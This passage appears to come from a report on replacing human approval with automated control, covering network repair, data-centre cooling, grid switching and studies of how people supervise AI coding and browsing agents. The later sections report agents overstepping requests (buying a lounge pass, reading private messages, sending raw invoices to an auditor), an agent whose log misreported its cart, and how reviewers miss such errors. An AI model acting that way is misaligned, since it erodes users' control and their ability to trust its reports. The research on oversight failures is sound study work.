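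For other faults, the evidence may only narrow the cause to several suspected components, and NetPilot works through them by trial and error. It carries out one action and waits to see whether the symptoms go away. If they don't, it reverses the action where it can and tries the next one. In a test on a small network, it restarted two switches without effect before restarting the right one, which took about 20 minutes in all.

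This works only if the wrong guesses are harmless, so NetPilot predicts the effect of each action before taking it. Its Impact Estimator takes recent traffic between racks, assumes each switch divides it evenly among the available paths, and calculates the load each link would carry after the action. From this it estimates how many servers would stay connected, how many packets the network would lose, and how full the busiest link would be. NetPilot discards any action that looks unsafe. It uses the last ten minutes of traffic to assess a restart, but the past several days of traffic to assess disabling a link, because the link may stay down for days.

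In tests that disabled parts of the network, the estimated load on the busiest link was never off by more than 5 percent of the link's capacity. Operators working by hand could be off by more than 20 percent, because they didn't have time to calculate effects more than one step away from the disabled part.

Poor estimates can also make people too cautious. In another incident, links stayed overloaded for almost six hours because the operators repeatedly calculated, wrongly, that the fix would be worse than doing nothing. When Wu and colleagues replayed the data, NetPilot found an effective alternative about five and a half hours sooner. An approval step would have helped little, because the approvers would have relied on the same faulty calculation.

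NetPilot also changes the basis for approving a fix. An engineer normally checks whether a proposed fix is the right one. NetPilot doesn't establish that, so it is more useful to check whether the action is safe to try. The software's safety assessments were better than the operators'.

Wu and colleagues designed NetPilot to run without human intervention from the start, with no advisory stage, although it records each decision for operators to examine later. The main reason they gave was speed, followed by lower costs and fewer midnight calls to engineers. Their evidence comes from a small test network, replays of past failures, and simulations. The main improvement they report, from a median of two hours to 20 minutes, compares real operators' times with experimental results. This makes a good case for trying the system but doesn't show how it performs in regular operation.

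### Five minutes to choose

A decade later, automatic mitigation was routine in at least one large cloud. In *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds* (2023), Namyar, Arzani and colleagues reported that an unnamed provider used automation for nearly 80 percent of its incidents. The provider's data showed that a mitigation had to be in place within five minutes of operators locating the fault. Manual mitigation took a median of two hours in NetPilot's data, which would be far too slow.

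The provider's software disabled any link above the rack switches that lost more than about one packet in a million, provided at least half of that switch's upward links were still healthy. This condition guards against cutting off a rack, but it doesn't account for how much traffic the remaining links will have to carry. When Namyar and colleagues simulated a link that lost about one packet in 100,000, disabling it hurt the slowest connections more than leaving it alone. The slowest 1 percent got 3.6 megabits per second or less with the link disabled, compared with 14.2 or less with it left on.

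Their program, SWARM, compares possible mitigations by their effect on connections across the whole data centre. An operator or an automatic system gives it the network's layout, the fault, typical traffic and a list of candidate actions. From these inputs, SWARM generates many random samples of traffic and the routes it might take. For each sample, it estimates how fast large transfers would run and how long small ones would take to finish. It then ranks the candidates by the measure the operator cares about most, such as the delay on the slowest small transfers.

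The candidates include doing nothing and switching a disabled link back on, which is useful when a second fault reduces capacity and a slightly faulty link becomes better than no link. In tests of the provider's most common kind of failure, SWARM chose to do nothing more than 35 percent of the time. When it ranked actions by delay on the slowest small transfers, its choice was never more than 0.1 percent worse than the best one. The nearest competitor, Zhuo and colleagues' rule of disabling a corrupting link if enough other paths remain, was up to 79.3 percent worse. Most of these tests ran on an emulated network with traffic and link speeds scaled down by a factor of 120, so the exact margins may differ in a real data centre.

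SWARM is only advisory automation, but its advice can go to another program with write access. For a network of more than 16,000 servers, SWARM needed up to five minutes to find the best mitigation. That could use up all the time allowed, leaving an engineer none to consider the advice.

The provider had already automated most of its responses, using rules that were easy to check and prevented the worst outcomes, before research showed that those rules often led to poor choices. *Enhancing Network Failure Mitigation with Performance-Aware Ranking* (Namyar, Ghavidel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that research, proposes to correct this with better software and does not suggest bringing back human approval.

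### Google's stages of automation

A chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* describes the company's own progress. It illustrates the stages with database failover, switching to a standby copy when the main database becomes unavailable.

| Stage | Google's example |
| --- | --- |
| No automation | An engineer switches the database by hand |
| A script for one system, kept outside it | An engineer has a failover script in a home directory |
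| A general script, kept outside the systems it serves | The engineer adds the database to a failover script that everyone uses |
| A script for one system, kept inside it | The database comes with its own failover script |
| No separate automation needed | The database detects the problem and fails over by itself |

None of these stages is advisory. In the middle three, an engineer typically notices the problem and starts the script, and the software does the rest. This resembles an approval step, except that the engineer has to diagnose the problem without a proposal from the software. Engineers also learn a lot about when a script works by running it many times, and at Google that experience may have substituted for an advisory period.

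The team that ran the database for Google's advertising business moved through these stages because manual failovers were too slow. In late 2008 it tested the database on Borg, Google's system for sharing machines among many programs. Borg moves programs between machines as often as once or twice a week, and each move of a main database required a failover. Failovers took 30 to 90 minutes, but the service's reliability target allowed no more than 30 seconds for each, which no procedure involving a person could achieve. In 2009 the team finished Decider, a program that completed failovers within 30 seconds 95 percent of the time.

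Automation became what Google calls the team's "only choice" only after the team decided to use Borg. For three years before that, the team had run the database in what Google calls a mature and managed state. It moved to Borg to get rid of routine maintenance and use its machines more efficiently, and it eventually freed about 60 percent of its hardware. The 30-second limit resulted from that decision. An organization can thus create operational pressure for itself by redesigning a system so that people have no time to act.

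Another case at Google did begin with something close to an advisory stage. Before a new cluster of machines could serve users, dozens of teams had to configure their software on it, and small mistakes caused long delays. Engineers wrote a set of tests called Prodtest that found and reported these mistakes, which people then fixed. A new cluster typically took six weeks or more to start serving traffic.

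Then senior management announced that five clusters would be ready for configuration on the same day in three months, and asked for all of them to be serving within a week. The engineers paired each test with a program to fix the problems it found. The fixes were supposed to be idempotent, meaning that running one twice had the same effect as running it once, so that teams could safely run them every 15 minutes. If a fix failed several times, the software stopped and notified a person. A small group could now get a cluster serving some live traffic in a week or two.

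So Google closed this loop because of a deadline. Prodtest had a good record of finding mistakes, but that was little evidence of whether software could correct them. Google later judged the approach "deeply flawed". Some tests passed and failed unpredictably, and some fixes weren't idempotent after all. When an unreliable test triggered one of those fixes, it could leave the system in an inconsistent state. An advisory period produces evidence about the work the software is already doing, which in this case was only diagnosis.

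Google also argues more generally against requiring approval for routine operations. Where the right response is well defined, it sees no sense in having a person press a button called "Allow system to continue to run". It considers manual oversight a waste when most changes are trivial or succeed with a simple restart and check. This argument is strongest when the remaining changes are harmless too. If 99 changes in 100 are trivial and the last could take down a service, the value of approval depends on whether the reviewer would catch that one. The trivial changes affect that value only by tiring the reviewer.

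For new clusters, Google eventually moved human approval from individual actions to the software that performed them. A security programme took away engineers' broad rights to log in to machines and run commands. Each team instead built a small server that could perform only specified actions, for specified users, and that logged every request. Other engineers had to review changes to this software before they took effect. Reviewers have to foresee the conditions in which the program will run, which can be difficult. Some of Google's earlier automation erased a large storage system because it treated any machine with an unused first disk as holding no data.

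## What happened when cooling plants and power grids moved past advice?

Unlike Facebook's repair software and Google's database failover, Google's cooling software had a real advisory stage. Google introduced it in 2016 to give advice, had put it in direct control of the equipment by 2018, and publicly explained why it made the change.

### Google's advice on cooling

Pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove the heat that servers give off. Operators run this cooling equipment by choosing setpoints, which are target values such as a water temperature. The best combination of setpoints depends on the weather and on how the machines affect one another, and Google (2016) said that nobody could write rules for every situation.

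Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One set of networks predicted the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more sets predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would keep the building within its operating limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out themselves.

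At one working data centre, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent. This reduced the PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1, by 15 percent, so a building with a PUE of 1.20 would improve to 1.17. The overhead fell by less than the cooling energy because it also includes electrical losses and other waste. Google showed energy use on a typical test day, with the recommendations switched on and later off. That is fairly good evidence that the software caused the drop, but it comes from one site on a day that Google picked.

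*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators had learned better practices from the software, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But they said that implementing its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without carrying out the recommendations by hand.

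In August 2018 Google announced that the software was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud reads the sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It chooses the combination that uses the least energy while meeting its safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checks the instructions and carries them out.

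A five-minute cycle means 288 decisions a day, and an operator who spent two minutes vetting and entering each one would need almost ten hours. But Google could have kept operator approval by adjusting the plant less often, because cooling had no equivalent of the 30-second limit that ruled people out of its database failovers. The case for direct control therefore depended on labour and energy costs. Google's head of data centres expected savings of "millions of dollars", according to VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018).

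### What replaced the operators' check

Google listed eight safety mechanisms for the new arrangement.

| Mechanism | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Uncertainty estimation | Rules out actions that the software has low confidence in |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action against constraints in the cloud, then against separate ones at the data centre |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud program in contact with the physical equipment |
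| Continuous monitoring | Watches for violations of the safety constraints |
| Automatic failover | Puts the system in a neutral state after a violation |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Backup rules | Run the plant by conventional methods when the AI is not in control |
| Human override | Lets operators take over at any time |

Only the human override requires a person to act while the plant is running. Two-layer verification is the closest replacement for the old approval step, because it comes between the decision and the equipment. Operators applied their judgement in advance when they wrote the constraints that the cloud program uses, so the check can't reject a bad action that nobody thought to forbid.

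When Google let the software act without approval, it also restricted the software to a narrower range of operating conditions and accepted smaller savings. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

Direct control improved cooling efficiency by 12 percent at launch and by about 30 percent nine months later, compared with the period before AI control. Both figures are below the 40 percent Google reported for the advisory system. But these 2018 figures measure energy per unit of cooling and come from a different comparison, so they don't show how much the narrower limits reduced efficiency.

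Gamble and Gao attribute the rise from 12 to 30 percent to the software learning from more data. The season may also have contributed. One operator was impressed that the software had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water, a technique that saves energy only in cold weather.

### A stricter test in two other buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence about a similar controller. The researchers, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, adapted the algorithm from Google's data centres to a university campus and a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months, they alternated daily between the new controller and Trane's conventional, rule-based one at each plant. They discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only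 hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the controller saved 13 percent of the energy at the mixed-use complex and 9 percent at the university, and stayed within the comfort limits about as often as Trane's rules did. These savings are well below Google's 30 percent. The buildings were harder to run, because their cooling load changes with the number of people inside, and Trane had tuned its rules before the test. A fairer comparison may also explain some of the difference. The savings were larger in cooler weather, which makes a seasonal effect in Google's figures more plausible.

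The controller that Luo and colleagues describe ran in a closed loop, although they call its output "recommendations". The building's management system applied these without human approval, after its own safety checks. If the controller found no safe action, it returned control of the plant to the conventional rules.

Every five minutes the controller generated about 100,000 candidate actions, each of them a combination of setpoints and on-off commands. A group of neural networks predicted the results of each action, and the controller treated disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty. It kept an action *a* only if, for every limit *u* on a future sensor reading,

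μ(a) + ασ(a) ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread of the predictions, and α sets how cautious the controller is. Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 10°C and α is 1. An action with a predicted temperature of 9.5°C passes if the spread is 0.3 but fails if it is 0.8. Among the actions that passed, the controller usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a penalty for uncertainty.

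Sometimes it instead favoured an action with a less certain effect on energy use, to learn from the result. It needed to do this because the conventional rules had produced the same settings so consistently that the predictions of neural networks trained on the plant's records often didn't depend on those settings. Cautious radio engineers create the same problem in mobile networks.

Writing the constraints was also difficult. Facility managers could easily tell when something was wrong, but they could not list every such situation beforehand. The team ended up with 59 constraints on the controller's actions and 24 on future sensor readings. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities. Some combinations of constraints left no permissible action, and others were so tight that both controllers violated them. The researchers had to work through these cases with Trane and the facility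 managers. An organization that replaces approval with constraints should expect to do the same, and it will probably discover some missing constraints only once the software is running.

### Rerouting electricity around a fault

A cooling plant can usually wait five minutes for its next adjustment, but customers who lose power want it back immediately. Most of them lose it because of damage elsewhere on their feeder, the line that carries electricity from a substation to homes and businesses. If a tree falls on the feeder, a protective device cuts off everyone beyond it. Many of them could get power from a neighbouring feeder if someone operated the right switches. Fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) software works out which switches to operate and, in some cases, operates them.

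Suppose a feeder has a circuit breaker at the substation, switches 1 and 2 along the line, and a tie switch at the far end that can connect it to a neighbouring feeder. A tree falls between switches 1 and 2, and the breaker opens. According to Oracle's *Manage Fault Location Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)* (2021), control-room software first confirms that the outage is more than momentary and that no operator opened the breaker deliberately, then requests fresh measurements from the line.

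Switch 1 has detected the fault current and switch 2 has not, so the fault must be between them. Opening both switches isolates it. The breaker can then close again to restore the customers before switch 1. To restore those beyond switch 2, the software looks for a tie switch to a neighbouring feeder, estimates how much power those customers were using before the fault, and calculates whether the feeder can carry the extra load. If several feeders can, it generally chooses the one with the most spare capacity.

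The operating mode determines what happens to the resulting plan. Oracle's *Setting the System FLISR Mode* defines the main modes as follows.

| Mode | What the software does |
| --- | --- |
| Disabled | Produces no restoration plan |
| Manual | Produces a plan, which an operator must execute |
| Automatic | Produces a plan and executes it |
| Restore Only | Uses the feeder to help its neighbours but does not handle the feeder's own faults |

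In manual mode, the operator can accept the preferred plan, choose an alternative or edit the individual steps. A utility can set the mode for the whole system and for each feeder, and the more restrictive setting applies. It can therefore try automatic switching on a few feeders while still requiring operator approval on the rest.

Even in automatic mode, the software doesn't always act on its own. If the customers beyond switch 2 need 3 megawatts and the neighbouring feeder has 4 to spare, the software carries out the plan. If the feeder has only 2, the software tries to spread the load across more feeders. If it still predicts an overload, it switches the event to manual mode, and an operator must review the plan. It does the same if it finds a tag or a truck on the line, which can mean people are working there.

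This is a sensible division of labour, because operators only have to approve the plans that deserve attention. But those plans may well arrive together, since spare capacity is scarcest when demand is high and a storm can cause many faults at once. Oracle also lists a setting named "FLISR_AUTO_EXECUTE_WITH_VIOLATIONS". The name suggests that a utility can let the software go ahead despite a predicted violation. If so, a configuration change would remove this remaining approval step.

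Operators may also have to finish a plan that the software started. If a switch doesn't respond, the software retries a set number of times, and it abandons a plan that exceeds its time limit. Some switches may have moved by then, so the operator first has to work out the state of the line.

### Six operators in a simulator

Manual mode should still save time, since the software does the analysis and the operator only has to check it. Burnham, Stamber and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories (2016) tested this in *Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-making (IGRID)*. They put six operators from Green Mountain Power, Vermont's largest electric utility, through five simulated outages using Oracle's software, with FLISR available in three and off in two. A former operator played the repair crews and other callers.

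In most cases, the operators used the FLISR plan as a guide and operated the switches themselves instead of letting the software execute it. In interviews afterwards, they described automation as valuable and as the future of their work, but most expected trust to be a problem. They also had some technical objections. In the outage that took longest to resolve, many disagreed with part of the plan.

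One operator had the opposite problem and followed a plan that was badly wrong. Because of an error in running the experiment, the software displayed a FLISR plan during an outage when FLISR should have been off. The plan came from another scenario and involved switches nowhere near the fault. The operator took several minutes to notice the mistake, undo the switching and start again. The incident shows that an approver can accept a badly wrong plan, but not how often that happens or how often FLISR produces one. In automatic mode, the same plan might have gone ahead with nobody watching. An automatic check that the switches were near the fault would have stopped it in either mode.

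Burnham and colleagues discarded that trial and two others, leaving 27. They found no strong indication that FLISR shortened outages. The slowest operator was the most experienced and made sure to understand every suggestion, while the fastest was a novice. With only six operators, neither pattern is statistically reliable. The operators were also new to Oracle's software, and none of them faced the same outage with and without FLISR, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

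The report nevertheless concludes that in complex, stressful outages a person working manually "always outperforms the automation". The experiment doesn't support this, but the report illustrates how it could happen with a model of a storm that damages two lines. An operator who accepts the first FLISR plan moves customers onto the line that fails next, while one who waits for the storm to pass can plan for both faults. The example is plausible, but the researchers chose its timings for illustration.

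Their records of 14,776 real outages show an average of 75 customer-hours lost per outage on feeders with some automation, compared with about 222 on other feeders. The records don't show whether the automation was in use at the time, so they can't settle the matter either.

The experiment suggests why advice alone may save little time. An operator who checks a plan thoroughly and then repeats it by hand does much of the original work again. Google's cooling operators liked the advice but had a similar complaint.

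### Chattanooga's automatic switches

EPB, the city-owned electricity distributor in Chattanooga, Tennessee, serves about 175,000 homes and businesses. It chose automatic switching for most of its network after its commercial and industrial customers said they needed reliable power. Between spring 2011 and spring 2012 it installed about 1,200 automated reclosers, switches that open when they sense a fault and briefly close again to test whether the fault has cleared. A federal grant let EPB move faster than it had planned.

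Before this, a repair crew often had to drive along a line to find the fault, then open switches by hand on either side of it. Now the new reclosers around the fault open automatically, and others close to bring in power from another substation. *Analysis of Electric Power Board of Chattanooga Smart Grid Investment* (Starke, Ollis and colleagues, 2017) reports that the local lines can reconfigure within 1 to 2 seconds. On the higher-voltage lines that feed the substations, a separate system takes 1 to 2 minutes.

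EPB seems to have skipped the advisory stage for the local lines, but it already had some experience with closed loops. Its older control system ran custom programs that isolated faults and restored power on the higher-voltage lines.

The average customer's time without power fell 44.8 percent, from 112 minutes a year when installation began to 61.8 when it finished. Interruptions per customer fell from 1.42 to 0.69 a year. Starke and colleagues estimate that 55.8 percent fewer customers lost power in a storm on 5 July 2012 because of the automation, which EPB had almost finished installing.

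EPB spent an average of $280 per customer on the system. Starke and colleagues, one of whom worked at EPB, estimated its benefit at $26.8 million a year, or $154 per customer. At that rate, the benefit would exceed the cost in less than two years. Most of it comes from businesses avoiding outage costs, so it goes to EPB's customers rather than to EPB.

Automatic switching probably didn't cause all of the improvement. The two periods compared may have had different weather. EPB also introduced meters that report outages, and tools that help crews find faults faster. The extra reclosers divide each feeder into shorter sections, so a fault cuts off fewer people even without rerouting power.

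Faster crews can shorten interruptions but can't easily explain why the number of interruptions halved. The speed of switching matters here because utilities usually don't count interruptions that last only moments. If EPB had required an operator to approve each plan, many of those brief interruptions would have lasted long enough to count as outages.

EPB hasn't automated every kind of switching. Its control-room FLISR software can plan isolation and restoration, but EPB uses it only to locate faults because equipment on the lines already does the rest. Another program can rearrange feeders in a closed loop to reduce losses and balance loads, but that would conflict with the automatic protection equipment, so EPB uses its output as advice for long-term changes. An existing closed loop can therefore be a reason to keep a newer program advisory.

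The reclosers can also make a fault worse. A fault pushes the wires apart, and when a recloser cuts the current, the wires swing back. Occasionally they touch and cause a second fault nearer the substation, which makes the next recloser open. This "marching fault" can continue until the whole circuit shuts down, even though each device has responded correctly to what it sensed. These faults are rare, and most went undiagnosed until EPB's new equipment provided detailed measurements. EPB then added logic that detects the pattern and stops the fault from spreading.

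### Adoption by 2026

Other utilities have reported gains similar in size to Chattanooga's. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) covers 266 FLISR operations at five utilities over a year. FLISR reduced the number of customers interrupted by up to 45 percent and the total minutes they spent without power by up to 51 percent. Because these are "up to" figures, they don't show the typical reduction.

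Adoption is still uneven. FLISR first appeared in the 1990s, but T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* (2026) reports that National Grid had only about 9 percent of its New York customers on FLISR circuits in March 2025, up from 6.4 percent a year earlier. The utility aims for 60 percent. The Californian utility PG&E had spent $194 million to equip about 30 percent of its circuits, for an estimated benefit of $828.8 million. That works out at about $2 for each minute of outage avoided, so the return depends heavily on how much a minute of electricity is worth to a customer. Utilities also have a regulatory incentive, since regulators scrutinise those with poor reliability figures.

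FLISR systems still have no standardised performance tests, according to Brian Deaver of the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit research organisation. He told T&D World that the institute is developing some so that utilities can find a system's limits before they install it. The need for tests is growing because older control logic assumed that power came only from the substation, and solar panels and batteries can now supply it from within a feeder.

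## Why does human approval weaken while it is still required?

An approval step works only if the reviewer has the skill to recognise a bad proposal and is paying enough attention to notice it. A company can require a reviewer's signature, but it can't guarantee skill or attention. Both tend to fade when the software is reliable, so the approval step may be least effective when the software's record looks best.

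### What supervising does to the supervisor

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can make the work left to humans more difficult. Designers automate whatever they can and leave operators to watch the software and take over when it fails. But both tasks depend on skills that operators maintain by running the process themselves.

Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring a plant may no longer be good at running it by hand. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. Their knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people build that knowledge by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations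 of operators would lack.

Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to respond to an automated system at short notice can't do this. An engineer woken at night by a request for approval is in much the same position.

People also struggle to keep watching a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't do it for more than about half an hour. Organizations can use alarms instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

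Even an alert and skilled operator may be unable to check the software's decisions, a job Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Companies often install the software because it decides better than the operator, using more information and more exact criteria. The operator can't repeat that reasoning in the time available, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Most of this concerns people watching a closed loop. Approvers have one advantage, because each proposal interrupts their work and requires a decision. But if nearly all proposals are good, approvers are still looking for rare events, and clicking "approve" can become as automatic as filling in the log. Bainbridge pointed out that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice in working out what to do, so advisory automation can also erode its reviewers' skills long before it has write access.

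Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. A company that bought the software to save labour may find this expense hard to justify.

### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists have since studied two related failures: complacency, which is checking reliable automation too little, and automation bias, which is giving its output more weight than it deserves. The Vermont grid operator who followed a switching plan from the wrong scenario showed automation bias.

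*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This looks less like laziness than a reasonable choice, because someone with four tasks, one of which almost never goes wrong, has good reason to watch the other three. A company that adopts an agent so that its engineers can do other work is therefore creating the conditions for complacency.

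Laboratory experiments tend to find that more automation improves results while it works but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. The harm seems greatest once software chooses actions instead of only analysing the situation. Advisory software can also choose which actions to recommend, so withholding write access may not avoid the problem. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. Their objection is a good reason not to apply exact laboratory figures to control rooms, but it doesn't show that control rooms are free of the problem.

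### What a 93 percent acceptance rate means

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for approval by default before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

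The 93 percent figure is compatible with fatigue but doesn't demonstrate it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 950 are good and 50 are bad. Two very different reviewers could produce the same log:

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad proposals rejected | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Good proposals rejected | 25 of 950 | 65 of 950 |
| Proposals accepted | 930 (93%) | 930 (93%) |
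| Bad proposals accepted | 5 | 45 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |

In general, if *g* is the share of proposals that are good, *f* the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects, and *c* the catch rate, then the acceptance rate is

A = g(1 − f) + (1 − g)(1 − c)

The approval log gives only *A*. Even an organization that knows *g* can't separate *f* from *c* without finding out which rejected proposals were bad.

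A very high acceptance rate can at least set an upper limit on the share of bad proposals that reviewers catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent, or 30 rejections per 1,000 proposals. If 50 of the 1,000 were bad, reviewers caught at most 60 percent of them, but if only ten were bad, they could have caught them all. The limit therefore depends on how often the agent makes bad proposals, which a busy reviewer may not know.

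According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans presented for their approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. They may well do so, but users can also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, whereas they have less to disagree with in a command that lists the files in a folder.

Users' settings are better evidence than the acceptance rate that many of them don't want to review each command. The acceptance rate counts only the prompts people still see, so it leaves out users who have stopped approving commands altogether. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5 percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules that were nearly as permissive, such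 as one allowing any Python program, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully has no basis for a decision.

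### Experiments that measure the catch rate

Measuring how often people catch bad proposals requires knowing which proposals are bad, and the simplest way to know is to plant some. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

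The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They caught about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in a low figure because it was arguing for an automatic check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and people would probably be more careful with their employer's database. But the commands were blatant, and subtle mistakes would have been harder to catch.

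*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly low rate in a different setting. Of 303 participants, 8.6 percent noticed that an attacker had compromised their agent.

People did much better in a preregistered experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of this overreach and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary actions.

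This test was easier than Anthropic's because the session was short, the prompts used plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, which gave participants frequent reminders to be careful. But some approvals may not have been mistakes, since some participants presumably thought the action was a good idea. Of the participants who were asked to approve each action, 88 percent allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21 percent allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling.

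Yan also tested asking less often as a remedy for fatigue. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When an overreaching action produced a prompt, they approved it 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent in the group that reviewed every action individually.

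Fatigue can't explain this, because the group with fewer prompts was more permissive. Part of the gap in approvals arose because cautious people who chose "never" didn't see some of the prompts. But that doesn't explain why the group blocked less overall, since that total includes automatic blocks. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan recruited some of this group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may also have differed from the start. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control, which suggests that asking reviewers how well they are supervising an agent is a poor way to check their supervision.

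The information in the approval prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless by themselves. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and later asks to send the auditor that file. The request looks harmless because the recipient is correct and the filename is unremarkable.

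They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the prompt displayed.

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's original instruction and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
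| Same facts, arranged to explain the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers caught 45 percent of the bad requests with the short description and 76 percent with the explained consequence. Most of the gain came from giving them more facts. Arranging the facts better may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows is statistically uncertain. The volunteers knew that their job was to judge requests, and half of the requests were bad, so a reviewer who sees one bad proposal a month would probably catch less than 76 percent.

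The better prompts also took about twice as long to review as the short description. For an engineer with 200 requests a day, the fullest explanation would add nearly an hour of reading. Operational pressure therefore discourages companies from using the prompts that make approval useful, and a company that does use them may have to ask for approval of fewer things.

A clearer display can also make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that browses the web. In the last study, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations) but barely changed their accuracy (0.18 standard deviations). Among people who missed the error, confidence in the agent's wrong answers rose by 0.85 standard deviations. These numbers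 are rough because each study had only 12 participants.

The studies suggest why people miss errors. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. One participant ordering food believed the agent's log, which said it had added three items to the cart, although the browser showed two. A reviewer who reads only the agent's account of its work can't catch a mistake in that account.

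Catch rates in these experiments ranged from about 5 percent after a long run of prompts to 76 percent when the prompt explained the consequence. They probably also depend on how rare bad proposals are, so an organization can't rely on a figure from another study. It can measure its own rate by planting harmless test proposals, as Anthropic did, but it should tell reviewers that it does so. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

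### From approving to monitoring

Some users respond to constant approval prompts by no longer approving each action and watching the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions automatically approved every action in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9 percent among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

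Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which may reflect "active monitoring" and a better sense of when to intervene. On this view, effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

The Decoder, a technology news site, drew a less reassuring conclusion from the same figures: experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". The automatic approval rate rose by more than 20 percentage points and the interruption rate by 4 points. The first rate is per session and the second per turn, so the two increases can't be compared directly. But if experienced users' turns contain more actions, interruptions per action may not have risen.

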